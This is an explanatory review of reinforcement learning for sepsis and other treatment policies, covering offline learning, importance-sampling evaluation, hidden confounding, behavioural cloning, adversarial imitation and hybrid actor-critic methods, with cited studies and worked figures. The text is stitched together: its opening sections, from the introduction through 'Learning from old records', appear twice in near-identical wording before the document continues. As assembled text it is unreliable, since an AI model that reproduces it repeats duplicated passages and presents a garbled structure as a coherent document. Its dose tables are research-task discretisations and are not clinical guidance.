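# Learning Treatment Policies from Clinicians: Demonstrations, Preferences and the Quality of the Expert Signal

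## Treatment policies and the ways clinicians shape them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision affects the situation for the next. Doctors often make such decisions. A doctor in intensive care gives a drug, watches the patient for a few hours and adjusts the dose, and an oncologist chooses a second line of therapy partly based on how the first one went. Statisticians call a rule for adjusting treatment in this way a dynamic treatment regime. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers have used reinforcement learning to search for good ones.

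Most research on learning treatment policies starts from records of what clinicians did. Clinicians can also state the goal, compare patients' courses, reject a system's advice, or estimate what another treatment would have done. How good the resulting policy can be depends heavily on the quality of these contributions.

### Treatment as a decision process

A decision process has five ingredients. The state $s_t$ describes the patient at step $t$: age, blood pressure, laboratory results, perhaps earlier treatments. The action $a_t$ is the treatment at that step. The transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ give the chance of each possible next state. The reward function attaches a number $r_t$ to each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is then a rule that maps the patient's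 current state to a treatment, or to a probability for each treatment, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

Many algorithms get there through the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

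The backward form of Q-learning that Yazzourh and colleagues describe starts at the last decision and fits a regression of the outcome on the state and treatment there. It then moves back one decision, fits another regression whose target includes the best value at the following step, and repeats this until it reaches the first decision. This recursion lets late outcomes affect how early choices are valued, so a death on the third day counts against choices made on the first.

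All this usually relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the current state contains everything in the patient's history that matters for what happens next. Yazzourh and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic in healthcare, and much of what follows describes how it fails.

### The sepsis task

The most common test problem in the field is sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs, so the dose matters. The main outcome may come days after the treatment decisions. The records come from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a public database whose widely used third version covers 53,423 admissions between 2001 and 2012.

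Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used data from 19,275 MIMIC patients with sepsis. They summarised 47 measurements per patient in four-hour windows, and asked at each window how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give. Each treatment had five levels: none, plus the four quartiles of the doses physicians had prescribed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) had already used this scheme. Combining the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was zero until the end of the trajectory (one patient's recorded sequence of states, treatments and outcomes), then positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

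The AI Clinician, a 2018 system that derived a sepsis policy from records of this kind, made the four-hour step the norm. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) gives a current version of the task, with fixed dose boundaries instead of quartiles. For a four-hour step, the boundaries work out as follows.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
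|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

They give a reward of 100 points for survival and 0 for death, and use a discount factor of 0.99, so survival twenty steps away is worth about 82 points now.

This task is only loosely standardized. In the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, 21% of patients died, while in that of Sun and Tang, 5.9% of stays ended in death. The two teams selected patients differently and counted deaths over different periods. Estimated policy values from different papers can therefore be compared only with some care.

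Small modelling choices also change the learned policy substantially. Gottesman and colleagues simplified the state by sorting patients' measurements into 100 clusters, then repeated the procedure from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. When they trained a policy that could only decide when to intubate, it recommended intubation far more than the clinicians did, because intubation was the only treatment available to it. The excess vanished once fluids and vasopressors were also available.

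The length of the time step is a similar choice. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, and the one- and two-hour policies were the most stable in retrospective estimates. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object to fixed steps altogether because doctors reassess patients when their condition requires it, not at fixed intervals. Their simulator lets the interval vary.

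### Learning from old records

A program learning a game can play badly a million times, but it would be irresponsible to let one learn that way on septic patients. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is therefore offline, as Zhao (2026) notes in a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Offline methods learn a policy from a fixed set of past records, without trying new treatments on patients.

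The behaviour policy, written $\pi_b$, is the way the clinicians in those records chose treatments. The database shows which treatment each patient received at each step but not how close the decision was, so researchers have to estimate the probability of each treatment. Sun and Tang do this by finding the recorded moments most similar to a given state and counting the treatments clinicians gave in them.

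Offline learning goes wrong most easily where those counts are near zero. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes no clinical sense. This happened because nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The data included almost no untreated patients who were as sick, so there were no deaths to count against withholding treatment.

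A common remedy is to exclude treatments that clinicians rarely chose. Sun and Tang use an algorithm that excludes any treatment whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold. The learned policy therefore can't discover a treatment nobody tried, but this seems to me no great loss, because the records contain no evidence about such a treatment.

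## Treatment policies and the ways clinicians shape them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each decision affects the situation the next one must address. Many medical treatments involve such sequences. A doctor in intensive care gives a drug, watches the patient for a few hours and adjusts the dose; an oncologist picks a second line of therapy partly based on how the first one went. Statisticians call a rule for adjusting treatment in this way a dynamic treatment regime. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers have used reinforcement learning to search for good regimes.

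Most of that research starts from records of what clinicians did. Clinicians can also write down the goal, compare patients' clinical courses, reject a system's advice, or estimate what another treatment would have done. The quality of those contributions strongly affects how good the resulting rule can be.

### Treatment as a decision process

A decision process has five ingredients. The state $s_t$ describes the patient at step $t$: age, blood pressure, laboratory results, perhaps earlier treatments. The action $a_t$ is the treatment at that step. The transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ give the chance of each possible next state. The reward function attaches a number $r_t$ to each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is then a rule that maps the patient's current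 state to a treatment, or to a probability for each treatment. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

Many algorithms get there through the action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

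In the backward form of Q-learning that Yazzourh and colleagues describe, the algorithm starts at the last decision and regresses the outcome on the state and treatment there. It then moves back one decision and fits another regression, whose target includes the best value at the following step, and repeats this until it reaches the first decision. Through this recursion, late outcomes affect the values assigned to early choices, so a death on the third day counts against choices made on the first.

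All this usually assumes that the current state contains everything in the patient's history that matters for what happens next (the Markov assumption). Yazzourh and colleagues say this is often unrealistic in healthcare.

### The sepsis task

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, is the most common test problem in the field. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The dose matters because too much fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs, and the outcome may come days after the treatment decisions. The studies use patient records from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which is a public database. Most use a version that covers 53,423 admissions between 2001 and 2012.

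In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used data from 19,275 MIMIC patients with sepsis. They summarised 47 measurements per patient in four-hour windows, and the task was to choose how much fluid and vasopressor to give in each window. Each drug had five levels, none plus the four quartiles of the doses that physicians had prescribed, which gave 25 possible actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) had already divided doses this way. The reward was zero until the end of the trajectory (one patient's recorded sequence of states, treatments and outcomes), then positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

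The AI Clinician, a 2018 system that derived a sepsis policy from records of this kind, made the four-hour step the norm. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) use a current version of the task with fixed dose boundaries instead of quartiles. For a four-hour step, their boundaries work out as follows.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
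|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

They give 100 points for survival and 0 for death, and train with a discount factor of 0.99, so survival twenty steps away is worth about 82 points now.

This task is only loosely standardized. In the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, 21% of patients died, compared with 5.9% in Sun and Tang's. The two research groups selected patients differently and counted deaths over different periods, so estimated policy values from different papers can be compared only with some care.

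Small modelling choices also change the learned policy a lot. Gottesman and colleagues simplified the state by sorting patients' measurements into 100 clusters, then repeated the procedure from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. When they trained a policy that could only decide when to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more than the clinicians did, because intubation was the only treatment available to it. The excess disappeared when fluids and vasopressors were also available.

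The length of the time step is a similar choice. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, and the one- and two-hour policies did best overall in retrospective estimates. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object to fixed steps altogether, because doctors reassess a patient when the patient's condition calls for it rather than at set intervals. Their simulator lets the interval vary.

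### Learning from old records

A program learning a game can play badly a million times, but nobody can responsibly let one treat septic patients badly while it learns. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is therefore offline, according to the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026). The program learns a policy from a fixed set of past records and does not try new treatments on patients.

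The behaviour policy, written $\pi_b$, is the way the clinicians in those records chose treatments. Researchers have to estimate its probabilities because the database records only which treatment each patient received at each step, not how close the decision was. Sun and Tang estimate them by finding the recorded moments most similar to a given state and counting the treatments clinicians gave in them.

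Offline learning goes wrong most easily where those counts are near zero. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The data included no untreated patients who were as sick, so no deaths counted against leaving such patients untreated.

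A common remedy is to restrict the learned policy to treatments that clinicians used reasonably often. The algorithm that Sun and Tang use, for example, excludes any treatment whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold. This rules out discovering a treatment nobody tried, but the records contain no evidence about such a treatment anyway.

### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

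Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data that a different policy produced, here the clinicians'. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which reweights the old records. If $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, each patient's return gets the weight

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the average of weight times return is the estimate. A patient counts heavily if the doctors did what the new policy would do but what doctors seldom do. A patient whose treatment the new policy would never give counts for nothing.

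To illustrate this weakness, suppose clinicians gave 98 of 100 patients in the same state a low dose and the other two a high dose, and a new policy always gives the high dose. The 98 patients get a weight of zero, and the other two get $1/0.02=50$ each. The estimated survival under the new policy is therefore the survival rate of those two patients, which can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Sequences make this much worse, because the treatments have to match at every step. The average stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues lasted 13 steps. If clinicians agreed with a new policy four times out of five, independently at each step, about 5.5% of 13-step patients would match it throughout. If they agreed half the time, one in 8,192 would. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most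 common choice retained only 167. The 25 were also unrepresentative, because their stays averaged only 3.7 steps.

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) states the formal requirement, called common support, that any treatment the new policy might give must have a nonzero probability under the behaviour policy. Where that fails, plain importance sampling leaves out the reward of the missing treatments, which amounts to scoring them zero. If survival is scored 100 and death 0, this is equivalent to assuming that every patient given an untried treatment dies.

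Steadier estimators have their own problems. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. When Gottesman and colleagues used a version of it, the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat all the others, including the physicians', because the only patients with nonzero weights were those who had needed neither. Another method is to build a statistical model of patients and simulate the policy in it. That method gave a value of 70, on a scale where the physicians' policy was worth about 30 and zero deaths over stays of average length would have been worth about 50.

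Recent work is more careful but still has the problem. Sun and Tang choose among policies partly by effective sample size, a measure of how many trajectories contribute after weighting. The four-hour policy they selected scored 94.9, with a 95% interval from 92.5 to 96.7 and an effective sample size of about 162. The clinicians scored 94.1, well inside that interval. Zhao asks for the same diagnostics routinely, along with several estimators and simple clinical baselines.

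### Hidden confounding

More data would help with rare treatments, but not with hidden confounding, where something missing from the record affects both the treatment and the outcome.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an emergency physician. A patient arrives with sepsis and undiagnosed heart failure. The heart failure makes the sepsis harder to recognise, so the team starts antibiotics late. It also makes the patient more likely to die. The database records the late antibiotics and the death, but not the heart failure.

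Suppose, for illustration, that the timing of antibiotics makes no difference. Of 200 patients, 100 have undiagnosed heart failure and 40% of them die, while 10% of the other 100 die. Doctors give late treatment to 80 of the patients with heart failure and 20 of those without it. Then 34 of the 100 late-treated patients die (32 plus 2), against 16 of the 100 early-treated ones (8 plus 8). The whole 18-point gap arises because undiagnosed heart failure is more common in the late-treated group, and a database a thousand times larger would contain the same gap. Early antibiotics may well help in reality, but we could not tell how much from these records.

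Even a slight influence on each treatment choice adds up over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues construct a case in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor alone decides the outcome, but the factor also slightly changes the chance of treatment at each decision. If it raises that chance from 41% to 59%, then after ten decisions, patients treated every time are 32 times as likely to have the good outcome as the bad one. Standard evaluation would wrongly attribute the good outcomes to the treatment, no matter how much data were available.

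Randomising patients again at each decision point breaks the link between the hidden factor and the treatment. Such trials are expensive and rare, though Yazzourh and colleagues describe one with 1,460 schizophrenia patients. Namkoong and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of a treatment, and compute the worst case within that limit. They tested this in a sepsis simulator with simulated clinicians, where the hidden factor affected only the first antibiotic decision. They could still tell the better policy from the worse one when they allowed for a shift of up to 5.6-fold, whereas cruder bounds could no longer do so at 1.75-fold.

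Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, fit several models that all reproduce the records, and make the policy avoid treatments whose estimated value differs between the models. Neither method recovers the missing fact, and both need someone with clinical knowledge to supply an assumption about how it could have affected treatments and outcomes.

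### Where clinicians enter

Clinicians shape treatment policies most obviously through the records of their treatment decisions. A trajectory that serves as an example of how to treat is called a demonstration. Behavioural cloning trains a model by supervised learning to predict the treatment a clinician gave, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would make the observed decisions look sensible. Both methods reproduce clinicians' habits. In the sepsis records that *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) analyses, the most common action is the lowest dose range of both drugs, and the paper warns that existing offline methods may learn to undertreat as a result.

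Clinicians also define rewards. Survival seems an uncontroversial goal, but it is observed only once, at the end, and gives little information about any single dose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* added clinically guided intermediate rewards for improvement in measures of the patient's condition. Whether such improvement is a fair proxy for survival is a medical judgement, which Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to make. Yazzourh and colleagues observe that the reward for a given situation can vary with the expertise of the physicians who define it.

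Clinicians may be able to say which of two afternoons in intensive care was worse even if they cannot give either one a numerical score. A judgement that one trajectory or treatment is better than another is a preference pair, and a learning algorithm can fit a reward function to many such pairs.

Clinicians also shape policies by reviewing them. A clinician who reads a learned policy may notice that it withholds treatment from the sickest patients, as in the example above, and ask the researchers to revise it. Once a system is in use, clinicians can override it by changing or rejecting its recommendations. Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore advice, so patients are treated according to a joint policy of clinician and system. Evaluating the system's advice alone does not measure that joint policy.

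Clinicians can also fill gaps in the evaluation by estimating what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. These estimates are called counterfactual annotations. Tang and Wiens show that adding them to the data as extra patients can bias the evaluation. For example, if half of patients always recover and half never do, whatever the treatment, every policy has a true value of 0.5. Suppose the data contain one record of each kind, and an expert correctly notes that the recovering patient would also have recovered on the other treatment. Adding this annotation as a new record gives two recoveries among three records, and the estimated value of a new policy becomes 2/3. Tang and Wiens instead split each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations, which keeps the mix of patients the same. They tested this method on toy problems and a healthcare-inspired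 simulator, using simulated annotations rather than ones from practising clinicians.

### What "clinician quality" can mean

Each of these contributions can be good or bad. Clinician quality here means how well a clinician's decisions or judgements match what is best for the patient. Correct judgement in this sense is easy to confuse with three other things.

Clinicians can be consistent and still be wrong. If a doctor gives every septic patient too little fluid, a model could predict her choices without error. Sun and Tang report how well their estimated behaviour policy predicts the clinicians' treatments, but a high score shows only that the clinicians were predictable, not that they were right. Consistency also makes imitation easier but evaluation harder, because a team that always does the same thing in the same state leaves no record of the alternatives.

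Doctors also differ in how skillfully they carry out a treatment. Two doctors may choose the same vasopressor dose, but one has it running twenty minutes sooner. The database may record the same action for both. Zhao notes that a recorded "action" can be the order rather than its delivery, in which case the quicker doctor's better outcomes are credited to the order. A policy can copy the order but not the skill with which she carried it out.

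Finally, a clinician may have information that the record lacks. Namkoong and colleagues mention visual impressions and conversations with patients, which are rarely recorded in coded form. They also mention that clinicians rely too heavily on past experience and are slow to correct mistakes, so an unexplained decision is not always a wise one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a doctor who knows about frailty and other illnesses that the recorded state omits. In the simulation, an aggressive treatment is more likely to help a low-risk patient than a high-risk one in the same recorded state, so the doctor can have good reason to treat them differently. The difference looks like inconsistency to a researcher who has only the recorded state, and a policy restricted to that state has to apply the same rule to both patients, however many of the doctor's decisions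 it was learned from.

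## Copying what clinicians did

Behavioural cloning starts from examples that pair a patient's state with the treatment the clinician gave. With $n$ trajectories, the usual objective is

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

where $a_t^i$ is the treatment that patient $i$ received at step $t$. If the model gave the clinician's choice a probability of 0.8, that decision adds 0.22 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0.

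To train a sepsis model this way, researchers first set some patients aside for testing. The model takes the state in each four-hour window and outputs a probability for each of the 25 dose combinations. The training program compares these probabilities with the doses the clinicians gave, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and goes through the records again. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, trained a neural network for up to 100 passes, stopping early if its predictions on separate validation patients no longer improved. They then calibrated their models so that, for example, a predicted probability of 30% meant that clinicians gave that treatment about 30% of the time.

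The cloning objective does not include the patient's outcome. A dose that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery, so a cloned policy copies clinicians' mistakes as faithfully as their good decisions.

### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will face the same kinds of cases it was trained on. A treatment policy's own actions can break this assumption. Suppose a cloned policy gives too little vasopressor in one window. By the next window, the patient's blood pressure is lower than clinicians would have let it fall. The records contain few such patients, so the policy's next choice is less reliable, and the patient's condition may become even less like those in the data.

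Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst-case bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the states that experts reach, $T$ the number of steps and $J$ the total expected cost, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{expert}})+T^2\varepsilon$$

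Three days of sepsis treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. With a 5% error rate, the bound on extra cost is $18^2\times0.05=16.2$ units, and the most any patient could incur is 18. If errors did not compound, the bound would be $18\times0.05=0.9$ units.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the quadratic growth using the example of a policy that gets completely lost after its first error. Over 18 steps, such a policy has a 60% chance of making at least one error and spends an average of about 6.5 steps lost. This average is well below 16.2 but still seven times the figure without compounding.

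Both numbers depend on assumptions. The lower one assumes that the 5% error rate holds in the states the policy itself produces, including unfamiliar ones, and that a single wrong treatment adds at most one unit to the total cost if an expert takes over afterwards. The second assumption fails where a missed dose can lead to an irreversible cardiac arrest. The higher number is a worst case, and it measures the shortfall from the clinicians rather than from the best possible treatment. It is uninformative when the error rate exceeds one in 18, or 5.6%, because the bound is then above the maximum cost. Models of clinicians' dosing can have much higher error rates. A sedation model described below matched the clinicians' choice among four options only 41.5% of the time.

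Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, ask the expert what to do in each state the policy reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again. They tested it on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The hospital equivalent would be to let a partly trained policy treat patients while a doctor noted what she would have done.

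More recent theory is more favourable to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the logarithmic loss given above. They show that for a given number of demonstrations the shortfall grows at most linearly with the number of steps, provided that the expert always makes the same choice in the same state and one rule covers every step. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, as when only survival counts, the shortfall need not grow with the number of steps at all. Their experiments, which used trained programs as the experts, mostly supported this on a simulated walking task and an Atari game.

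Clinicians do not fit these conditions well. Two doctors often treat the same recorded state differently, and Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general if every step carries a reward, though growth can still be linear if mistakes are recoverable. They also assume that the model class contains the expert's policy. A model based only on the recorded state can't represent the policy of a doctor who responds to frailty that the database omits.

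### The whole spread or the usual choice

A cloned model outputs a probability for each treatment, and researchers have to decide how to choose a treatment from those probabilities. Suppose that in some state clinicians gave a low dose to 60% of patients, a medium dose to 30% and a high dose to 10%. One option is to draw treatments at random in those proportions. This reproduces how often clinicians gave each dose, but not their reasons for choosing it. If they gave the high dose to patients who looked worse than their charts suggested, the policy would give it to a random tenth of patients instead.

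The other option is to recommend the most common choice, here the low dose, to everyone in that state. Matsson and colleagues build policies of this kind from decision trees, which sort patients by a short series of questions into groups that clinicians treated similarly. A doctor can read the tree and check whether the groups make sense. More generally, the policy can keep the $k$ most common treatments in each state and rescale their probabilities:

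$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in \text{top-}k(s)}\hat\pi_b(a'\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in\text{top-}k(s)$$

With $k=2$, two thirds of patients in the example would get a low dose and the rest a medium dose. A variant always picks whichever of the $k$ most common treatments had the best average observed outcome among similar patients in the tree.

They tried this on two sets of real clinicians' decisions. The first covered 1,565 patients in a US rheumatoid arthritis registry, with eight treatment options. The reward was 10 minus the patient's score on a disease activity index at the next visit, so higher values are better. The second covered the first 24 hours of treatment for 11,482 sepsis patients in MIMIC, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The values below are retrospective estimates from weighted importance sampling, averaged over 50 random splits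 of the data.

| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample size | Sepsis value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, rescaled | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3.0 to 7.3 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 1.7 to 19.3 |
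| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The last row shows that the estimator can be unreliable. A policy that picks doses at random has an estimated survival rate of about 99% among sepsis patients, but that estimate rests on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The estimates for the reinforcement learning and outcome-guided policies have much the same problem.

The arthritis result for the most common treatment is much better supported than the sepsis result. It corresponds to a disease activity score about 1.8 points lower per visit than under the clinicians, and the middle half of the 50 estimates lay well above the clinicians' range. The equivalent sepsis gain is only about one percentage point of survival, and the middle half of the estimates, from 66.8 to 82.9, included the clinicians' value. Keeping the three most common treatments gave a less variable sepsis estimate.

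Even the better-supported estimates could be too favourable, because they assume that there is no hidden confounding. Patients who received the usual treatment at every visit may have been more straightforward cases, which would explain some of the apparent benefit. Matsson and colleagues raise this concern about the outcome-guided policy in particular, because a treatment that doctors reserved for healthier-looking patients would have a better average outcome whether or not it worked.

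Recommending the most common choice removes the odd decisions of individual clinicians, including some that were right for reasons missing from the record. It also keeps any error that most clinicians share and applies it to every patient. (A later section covers how far a majority can outperform its members.) The arthritis data may show such an error. Doctors mostly left patients on their current drug, and in one large group the chance of a switch at a given visit was below 7%. When the researchers raised the probability of switching above the clinicians' rate, estimated disease activity mostly fell further. The variance also rose a lot, so this is only a hint that doctors changed drugs too rarely. If they did, a policy that follows their most common choice would also change drugs too rarely.

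### Adversarial imitation

Cloning fits each decision separately and ignores where the decisions lead. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, match something broader, called the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy produces each combination of state and treatment:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

A policy that lets blood pressure drift far below the usual range has a different occupancy measure from the clinicians', even if each of its choices looks reasonable on its own.

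The method trains a second model alongside the policy. This model, the discriminator, takes a state and a treatment and outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from the expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describe the training loop in much the same way:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states it reaches and the treatments it chooses.
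2. Label the expert's pairs 1 and the policy's pairs 0, and train the discriminator to classify them.
3. Give the policy a reward based on the discriminator's output, such as $-\ln(1-D(s,a))$, and improve the policy by reinforcement learning.
4. Return to the first step.

With that reward, a decision that the discriminator rates as 90% likely to be the expert's earns 2.3, and one rated at 10% earns 0.1. As the policy improves, the two sets of pairs become harder to separate. If they became identical, the discriminator could do no better than output 0.5 every time.

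Ho and Ermon tested the method on simulated physical control tasks, where it beat competing methods by a wide margin. The first step is a problem in medicine, because running the current policy means treating patients with it. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) replaces the patients with a model that is learned from the records and predicts the next state. The model predicts only one step ahead from each recorded state, because its errors would also build up over longer simulations.

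In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) train a policy without running it. Their network gives each treatment a score $f(s)[a]$. The scores determine the treatment probabilities, as in ordinary cloning, but the sum $\sum_a e^{f(s)[a]}$ also serves as a model of how common the state $s$ is. Training fits the treatment probabilities and the state model to the records at the same time. They report consistent gains over other offline imitation methods on control tasks and in healthcare. The state model is still only a stand-in for the states the policy would reach with patients, because those states are never observed during training.

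Adversarial imitation reproduces clinicians' errors more thoroughly than cloning does, because it also aims to reproduce the consequences of those errors. If doctors habitually gave too little fluid and a new policy gave enough, the policy's patients would have better blood pressure than those in the records. The discriminator could then easily distinguish the two groups, and the policy would earn a low reward because of the improvement. Smart Imitator, described in a later section, tries to avoid this by grading the clinicians' decisions instead of treating them all as equally good.

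### Adding a reward to imitation

Hybrid methods train a policy on both a reward and clinicians' choices. The reward can help the policy avoid clinicians' bad habits, while their choices are meant to keep it from selecting treatments nobody would consider.

Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, do this in the most direct way. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses treatments and another (the critic) estimates their long-run reward. The clinicians' choices enter the actor's objective:

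$$J(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{RL}}(\theta)-\lambda\,J_{\text{SL}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the actor's parameters, $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward and $J_{\text{SL}}$ measures how far the actor's treatments are from the clinicians'. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two objectives, from ordinary actor-critic learning at 0 to behavioural cloning at 1.

The data came from 8,860 adult MIMIC admissions, divided into ten-minute steps. At each step the policy decided whether to take the patient off the ventilator and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give. The reward combined terms for stable vital signs and the result of stopping ventilation with a penalty for each hour on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues compared the method with the same actor-critic algorithm without the clinician term.

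The supervised version reached 99% agreement with clinicians on ventilation after 20 training episodes instead of 60, and its final agreement was 99.55% against 99.48%. High agreement is easy to reach here, because the state included whether the patient was currently on the ventilator. A patient ventilated for 24 hours has 144 ten-minute steps. If doctors took the patient off once in that time, a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would agree with them at 143 of the 144 steps, or 99.3%.

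Sedation was a harder test. Both versions matched the clinicians' dose level 41.5% of the time, but the supervised version had a lower mean squared error (2.49 against 3.10).

These numbers measure agreement with practising clinicians, and the study did not estimate what would happen to patients under the learned policy. Its claim that staying closer to clinicians improves the therapeutic effect therefore assumes that the clinicians were right. The $J_{\text{SL}}$ term treats every recorded dose as correct, so if doctors habitually sedated too deeply, it would push the policy to do the same. The reward could counteract this only if the harm appeared in the vital signs or the time on the ventilator. The researchers excluded patients who were not discharged from intensive care, which removes treatments that preceded deaths there, but patients often survive poor doses, so these can remain in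 the data.

WD3QNE, a sepsis method from Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, uses clinicians' choices more selectively. It estimates action values, and the clinicians enter only in the target that the estimate has to match. Severity decides which target applies, as measured by SOFA, a standard score of organ failure in which higher is worse:

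$$y=\begin{cases} r+\gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{clin}}) & \text{if SOFA}<5\\ r+\gamma\, \tilde Q(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the first line, $a'_{\text{clin}}$ is the treatment that the clinician gave at the following step. In the second, $\tilde Q(s')$ is the estimated value of the best treatment at that step, which Wu and colleagues calculate as a weighted average of two estimates, one that tends to be too high and one that tends to be too low. They therefore estimate a treatment's value by assuming that clinicians choose the next treatment in mild cases and the algorithm chooses it in severe ones. They chose this dividing line because earlier work on mild sepsis had linked closer agreement between a learned policy and clinicians to better survival.

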